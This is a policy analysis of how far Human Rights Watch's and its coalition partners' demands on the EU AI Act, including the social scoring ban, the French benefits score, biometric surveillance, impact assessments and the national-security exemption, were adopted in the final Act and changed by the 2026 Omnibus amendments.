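| | Joint statement, November 2021 | Human Rights Watch, November 2021 | Joint statement, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before deployment | Before purchase or deployment, and again after major changes | Before each deployment |
| Publication | Results in the EU database | Full publication | Full publication |
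| Consultation | Not specified | Hearings or similar for government systems, and advice from equality bodies | Civil society and affected people |
| People in poverty | No separate test | Separate test for welfare systems | No separate test |

The poverty test most distinguishes Human Rights Watch's version. An agency would have to assess whether a new system lowers benefits overall, or makes them harder to get for informal workers and people without reliable internet access. A standard bias check could miss these effects because, for example, a system that cuts everyone's payments by a tenth treats all groups alike.

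The timing of assessments also matters, because rejecting a system costs little before it is bought. The British government, for example, resisted wider changes to the Universal Credit formula on the grounds that they would cost too much. When Human Rights Watch announced the July 2023 statement, it said the groups also wanted assessments during development, but the demand in the joint text covers only assessments before deployment.

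All three versions let deployers assess themselves, which is a weakness because an agency that has already chosen a product has little reason to find fault with it. Human Rights Watch proposed an independent national body to inspect systems and investigate them at the public's request, with fines for agencies that skipped their assessments. The joint statement relied more on publicity and complaints. Neither addressed the burden on small deployers, such as a school or a village council, which might have nobody able to judge the software.

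Every deployer would have to register each use of a system in the public EU database, along with its purpose and the results of the impact assessment. People would also receive notice that a high-risk system was in use. Human Rights Watch asked for the dates of use, the specific benefits programme and all versions of the source code. The demand for source code is the hardest to defend for fraud detection, because a published formula could help organised fraudsters avoid detection.

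The 2021 draft gave affected people no way to complain under the Act. The groups proposed a right not to be subject to prohibited or non-compliant systems and a right to a clear explanation of decisions made with AI, both enforceable in court. They also proposed letting public-interest organisations lodge their own complaints, which would help people who do not know that software played a part in their case or who cannot afford a lawyer. A complaint would trigger an investigation. Human Rights Watch, which had asked for a right of appeal, pointed to American states that had handed identity checks for unemployment benefits to a private company. Many of these states had no clear or quick appeals process, so people the software failed to recognise could abandon their claims.

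### What the trilogue statement added

By July 2023 the groups were responding to the Council's and Parliament's versions as well as the Commission's draft. Thirteen organisations drafted the new statement, and Human Rights Watch again only signed it. It is number 84 on the list of signatories in Statewatch's *EU: Civil society calls for rights to be prioritised in secret AI Act "trilogue" negotiations*. The list has 150 entries, but at least two organisations appear twice.

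The groups called on negotiators to reject the Council's exemption for AI developed or used for national security. The exemption would remove these systems from the whole Act, including its bans. A government could ban its police from scanning a crowd live and still let its intelligence service do so with the same cameras. The Council had a legal argument, since the EU treaties leave national security to member states. But the treaties do not define the term, and a government could stretch it to cover a protest movement.

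They also opposed a new filter in Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The Commission's draft classified any system meant for a use on the high-risk list as high-risk. Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), a later statement that Human Rights Watch did not sign, explains the changes that the Council and Parliament each proposed. The Council wanted to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted to include only those posing a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Parliament's version, a provider who saw no such risk would have to notify a national authority, which would have three months to respond.

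Under the Council's wording, a company selling fraud scores could argue that its product only suggests which files to open and that staff make the decision. If that argument succeeded, the benefits office using the scores would also escape its duties for high-risk systems. A filter is useful because the listed areas also cover harmless tools, such as a program that sorts application forms by date. The groups objected that providers would decide whether their own systems were high-risk "without accountability or oversight". This was fair criticism of a filter that providers apply alone, but it overstated the problem with Parliament's version, which gave an authority time to object. That authority might still have had too few staff to read providers' notices.

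The July statement also called for clear duties on providers of general-purpose AI, models that other companies build into their own products, so that smaller firms would not be held responsible for flaws they could not fix. The 2021 goals had not mentioned these models. The statement left out two of those earlier goals, on environmental reporting and technical standards.

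## How much of this did the final Act adopt?

The table compares fifteen demands made by Human Rights Watch or its coalition partners with the Act as published in the Official Journal in July 2024. The Act met two in full, eight in part and five not at all.

| Demand | Adopted provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the social-scoring ban to private companies | Article 5(1)(c) applies to everyone | Met |
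| Keep benefit systems high-risk and add health and life insurance | Annex III, point 5, lists both | Met |
| Name welfare scores in the ban and prohibit developing them | Article 5(1)(c) names no sectors and covers only sale, putting into service and use | Not met |
| Extend the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities to poverty and migration status | Article 5(1)(b) adds "a specific social or economic situation" | Partly met |
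| Ban live biometric identification by everyone | Article 5(1)(h) bans it for law enforcement, with exceptions | Partly met |
| Ban identification from recordings | Article 26(10) allows it under conditions | Not met |
| Ban emotion recognition | Article 5(1)(f) bans it at work and in education | Partly met |
| Ban biometric categorisation | Article 5(1)(g) bans inferring certain sensitive traits | Partly met |
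| Ban predictive policing | Article 5(1)(d) bans some predictions about individuals | Partly met |
| Impact assessments by all high-risk deployers | Article 27 covers public bodies and some companies | Partly met |
| Public registration of every high-risk use | Article 49 covers public authorities, with a hidden section for police and migration | Partly met |
| Enforceable rights to complain and to an explanation | Articles 85 and 86 | Partly met |
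| No exemption for national security | Article 2(3) exempts it entirely | Not met |
| No filter on the high-risk list | Article 6(3) contains one | Not met |
| A procedure for adding bans | Regular review, but a new ban needs a new law | Not met |

### Social scoring and the French benefits score

In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 5 no longer limits the social-scoring ban to public authorities, so the ban covers landlords as well as benefits offices. Lawmakers also removed "trustworthiness" from the article and "for general purpose" from the recital, two of the phrases that had made the ban's scope unclear.

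The final Act kept other wording that had been criticised. The ban still covers scoring only if it takes place "over a certain period of time" and leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated setting. The new recital 31 also protects lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose, which gives a benefits agency much the same defence as the old recital did.

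The French family-benefits agency, CAF, can therefore no longer argue that its risk score does not measure trustworthiness. Its position on the harm test depends largely on the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published on 4 February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, but they are the most detailed official reading of the ban.

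One of the Commission's examples of a banned system resembles CAF's. In it, a welfare agency estimates the probability of fraud among recipients of household allowances, using facts with no apparent link to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or behaviour on social platforms. The Commission adds that an agency may still estimate fraud risk from lawfully collected data that are relevant to allocating the benefit. A footnote to the example ends with the abbreviation CNAF, which stands for the national fund that heads the CAF network, but the Commission does not say that the French score is illegal.

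The guidelines weaken CAF's argument that a check is only a modest burden. Singling people out for extra inspections can count as unfavourable treatment even if it causes no particular harm. An agency also can't defend itself by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision if the score plays a sufficiently important role in that decision. If a supervisory authority investigates, the agency has to show that its data are relevant and the treatment is proportionate.

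CAF's best remaining defence is that the data in its score are relevant to the benefits it pays. Income, rent and the number of children help determine family benefits, so a score built only on such facts would probably pass the test about unrelated settings. It could still fail the proportionality test if, for example, it led CAF to inspect mostly poor single parents without good reason. Whether the French score is legal therefore depends on its variables and its effects. The amendment that Human Rights Watch and its partners proposed in October 2023 would have made it much clearer how the ban applies to benefit scores.

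The Commission's guidelines also suggest that the ban can cover some job-seeker profiling, which Human Rights Watch had feared it would miss. They give the example of a labour agency that scores unemployed people partly on marital status, chronic illness or addiction, and a footnote compares this with Poland's abandoned system. Austria's algorithm also used health data, so on this reading it might fall under the ban.

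On ordinary ratings and credit scores, the Commission sided with the critics of a wide ban. Passengers' ratings of a driver and credit scores based on relevant financial data normally fall outside the ban. But the Commission partly accepted the groups' argument that a score which helps one person disadvantages another. Giving some people rewards or priority, for example in housing, may count as less favourable treatment of the rest.

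Amnesty International's *EU Simplification* (2025) still argued that welfare systems like Denmark's should be defined as social scoring and banned. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities had announced no enforcement action under any of the Act's bans, including the one on social scoring, a year after they took effect in February 2025.

A benefits score that falls outside the ban is probably high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It does not name fraud detection, so an agency could argue that a system for choosing whom to check is not covered, because that choice comes before any of those decisions. The argument is weak if the checks regularly end in demands for repayment.

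The Act may not cover some of the harms in Human Rights Watch's 2021 report at all. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* requires an AI system to infer from its input how to generate its output. Software that recalculates a housing allowance by a fixed formula arguably doesn't do this, even if its errors leave thousands of families short of money.

### Faces, feelings and predicted crimes

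The final Act kept the draft's exceptions allowing police to use live identification for missing people and other victims, terrorist and similar threats, and suspects in listed crimes. The final list has 16 types of offence, down from 32 in the Commission's draft, and no longer includes forging administrative documents. The crime must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the draft.

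Lawmakers also added safeguards for police use of real-time biometric identification. Police must complete an impact assessment before using it. In an emergency, they may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. No decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may be based solely on a match.

In its April 2024 review, published by Amnesty International, the coalition warned that the Act "paves the way to legalise" live facial recognition. The warning is fair, but police can use the ban's exceptions only where a national law permits it, and governments may set stricter limits. As in the draft, the ban does not cover companies that scan people for their own purposes.

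Police generally need approval from a judicial or administrative authority to use biometric identification on recordings, but they may request it up to 48 hours after starting. They do not need approval for the initial identification of a suspect if they rely on objective facts linked to the offence. The offence does not have to be serious, which supports the coalition's complaint that suspicion of any crime may be enough.

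The distinction between live and recorded images matters in Hungary, which banned public LGBT events in March 2025. Twenty member states condemned both the ban and the use of facial recognition against people attending, according to Human Rights Watch's World Report 2026. The Act does not include attending a banned march among its permitted grounds for live identification. If police search recordings afterwards, the Act's ban on live identification does not apply, and its duties for high-risk systems had not yet started. Human Rights Watch discussed the case as a breach of the rule of law and did not mention the AI Act.

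The coalition's review is less reliable on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. It describes both as prohibited in workplaces and education, but only the emotion recognition ban is limited to those settings, and it has an exception for medical or safety reasons. The categorisation ban applies everywhere and forbids using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not cover gender or disability, and law enforcement may still categorise biometric data. The review is right that border guards may still use emotion recognition, including AI lie detectors of the kind the groups had opposed since January 2021.

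The Act's ban on predictive policing covers predictions that a particular person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, because police can combine a profile with other information. Police may also use software to support an officer's assessment that is already based on verifiable facts about a crime. Maps that predict where burglaries are likely generally fall outside the ban because they do not assess individuals.

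### Impact assessments, registration and redress

SpringLex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems. It requires the same of any deployer of a system for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Other companies that use software to sort job applications do not have to do this, although that software is usually high-risk too.

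The duty starts before deployment, whereas Human Rights Watch wanted it to start before purchase, and there is no separate test for effects on people in poverty. According to the coalition's review, a deeper weakness is that deployers must list the risks and say what they will do if harm occurs, but need not prevent the risks or decide whether they are acceptable. At a late stage, negotiators also removed a requirement to involve affected people and outside groups.

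Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, and private deployers may do so voluntarily, according to recital 131 of the Act (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024). Registrations for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section of the database. A journalist could look up a benefits office's fraud-scoring system but not a border agency's system for assessing travellers.

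The Act's provisions on redress are somewhat stronger than the coalition suggested. In its review, the coalition criticised the Act for not letting public-interest organisations complain to national authorities, but Article 85 opens complaints to "any natural or legal person", which includes organisations. The groups had wanted authorities to be obliged to investigate complaints, but the Act only requires them to take complaints into account. Article 86 lets people ask a deployer to explain the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. Deployers must also tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. The Act does not include a general right to be free from non-compliant systems.

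### National security and the filter

The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. A camera network that police also use for ordinary crime therefore remains subject to the Act. The coalition objected that there is no clear national procedure for checking whether a government's security claim is genuine.

The exemption for systems on the high-risk list is narrower than the groups feared. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page. Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* lists four ways to qualify: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing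 human judgement, or does preparatory work. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The Act's ban on exempting profiling systems from the high-risk category matters most for welfare. A company selling fraud scores cannot claim the exemption, because scoring claimants from their personal data is profiling. For other systems, the provider still decides whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system. The final Act dropped Parliament's proposal to give an authority three months to object.

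### Two verdicts on the Act

Human Rights Watch's World Report 2025 called the Act "seminal progress" in regulating AI. It credited the Act with banning social scoring, limiting remote biometric surveillance and requiring risk assessments. It criticized the "significant loopholes" for national security, law enforcement and border policing, and said the law put companies' liability risks ahead of human rights risks.

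This verdict is one paragraph in a chapter on the EU's whole year, and it makes the gains look larger than they were. It does not mention that many private deployers need no impact assessment. It also leaves out the conditions on the scoring ban, though Human Rights Watch had argued in October 2023 that neither the Commission's nor Parliament's version of the ban would cover CAF.

The coalition's review is harsher and much more detailed. Besides impact assessments and registration, it credits the Act with setting accessibility rules for high-risk systems and requiring developers of some large general-purpose models to document their energy use. It also welcomes the partial bans as a signal that the EU will draw red lines.

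The faults listed in the review go well beyond police exceptions. Under the Act, EU companies may export systems that are banned inside the EU. The high-risk list omits tools that forecast migration, and the EU's large migration databases have until 2030 to comply. The review does not discuss social scoring, on which Human Rights Watch had done most of its own work.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

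The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU signed on 8 July 2026, postponed most high-risk duties before they took effect. The duties for systems on the Annex III list, including those used for benefits, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

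The start date for impact assessments also moved to December 2027. Deployers may now reuse relevant parts of their data-protection assessments in these impact assessments, which saves work but could encourage agencies to treat rights problems as data-protection problems.

Older systems are also exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly after the starting date. *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), warns that providers will rush non-compliant products to market before that date. Even unchanged systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are meant for public authorities. A benefits agency could therefore use an older high-risk scoring system without complying until almost nine years after Human Rights Watch's report. The delay does not apply to the Act's bans.

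Providers that use the filter must still register. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) counts this as stopping a major rollback. But providers no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons or the countries where they sell the system. Human Rights Watch had criticised the planned database in 2021 for showing too little information.

The Omnibus also added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026, one on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems that create child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers can evidently extend Article 5 within months when they agree, though they did so by passing a new law. AlgorithmWatch objects in *The AI Omnibus* that the additions came at the last minute in a package that weakened other protections.

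The procedure Human Rights Watch requested in 2021 might have allowed new bans without reopening the rest of the Act. The final Act, like the draft, lets the Commission extend the high-risk list but not the bans in Article 5, with good reason. EU treaties let legislators delegate only non-essential parts of a law, and a decision to outlaw a technology is hard to call non-essential.

No Human Rights Watch position on the Omnibus has come to light. The organisation is not among the groups that joined Amnesty International in urging lawmakers to reject the deal of 7 May 2026, and it is not listed as a signatory of Amnesty's *Open Letter*. Its World Report 2026 criticised the Commission's "deregulation effort", but over deforestation and companies' supply chains.

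### Who persuaded the lawmakers?

In its review, the coalition claims it convinced EU institutions that impact assessments were needed and persuaded them to impose transparency duties on deployers. The timing is consistent with this claim, since the Commission's draft contained neither requirement and the groups had asked for both in November 2021.

Both ideas also had support inside the institutions before the trilogues. The Council's December 2022 position required many public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems. Parliament's June 2023 position included a fundamental rights impact assessment, which its negotiators then had to defend against governments. Campaigners may have supplied the idea or strengthened the case for something these negotiators already wanted, and the adopted text doesn't show which.

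The bans also have several possible origins. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data-protection bodies, jointly called for a general ban on recognising people in public spaces and a ban on all social scoring. Their opinion came five months before the coalition's statement, but after Human Rights Watch signed the first joint letter on biometric surveillance.

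Governments had more success on policing and security. The national-security exemption sought by the Council survived despite the coalition's opposition. Police also kept the use of recordings and a closed section of the database. The coalition blames industry lobbying for the filter, but the Council and Parliament had each proposed a version of it, so companies did not have to persuade negotiators who opposed the idea.

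The Act contains none of the demands that were particular to Human Rights Watch, such as the poverty test, assessments before purchase, public hearings and publication of source code. Their adoption would have been the clearest evidence of the organisation's own influence. Article 5 also lacks the main wording that Human Rights Watch and two partners proposed in October 2023, namely the list of benefit-related scores and the ban on development. The demand that was adopted in full, extending the scoring ban to private companies, already had the backing of the Council and Parliament's lead negotiators by that month.
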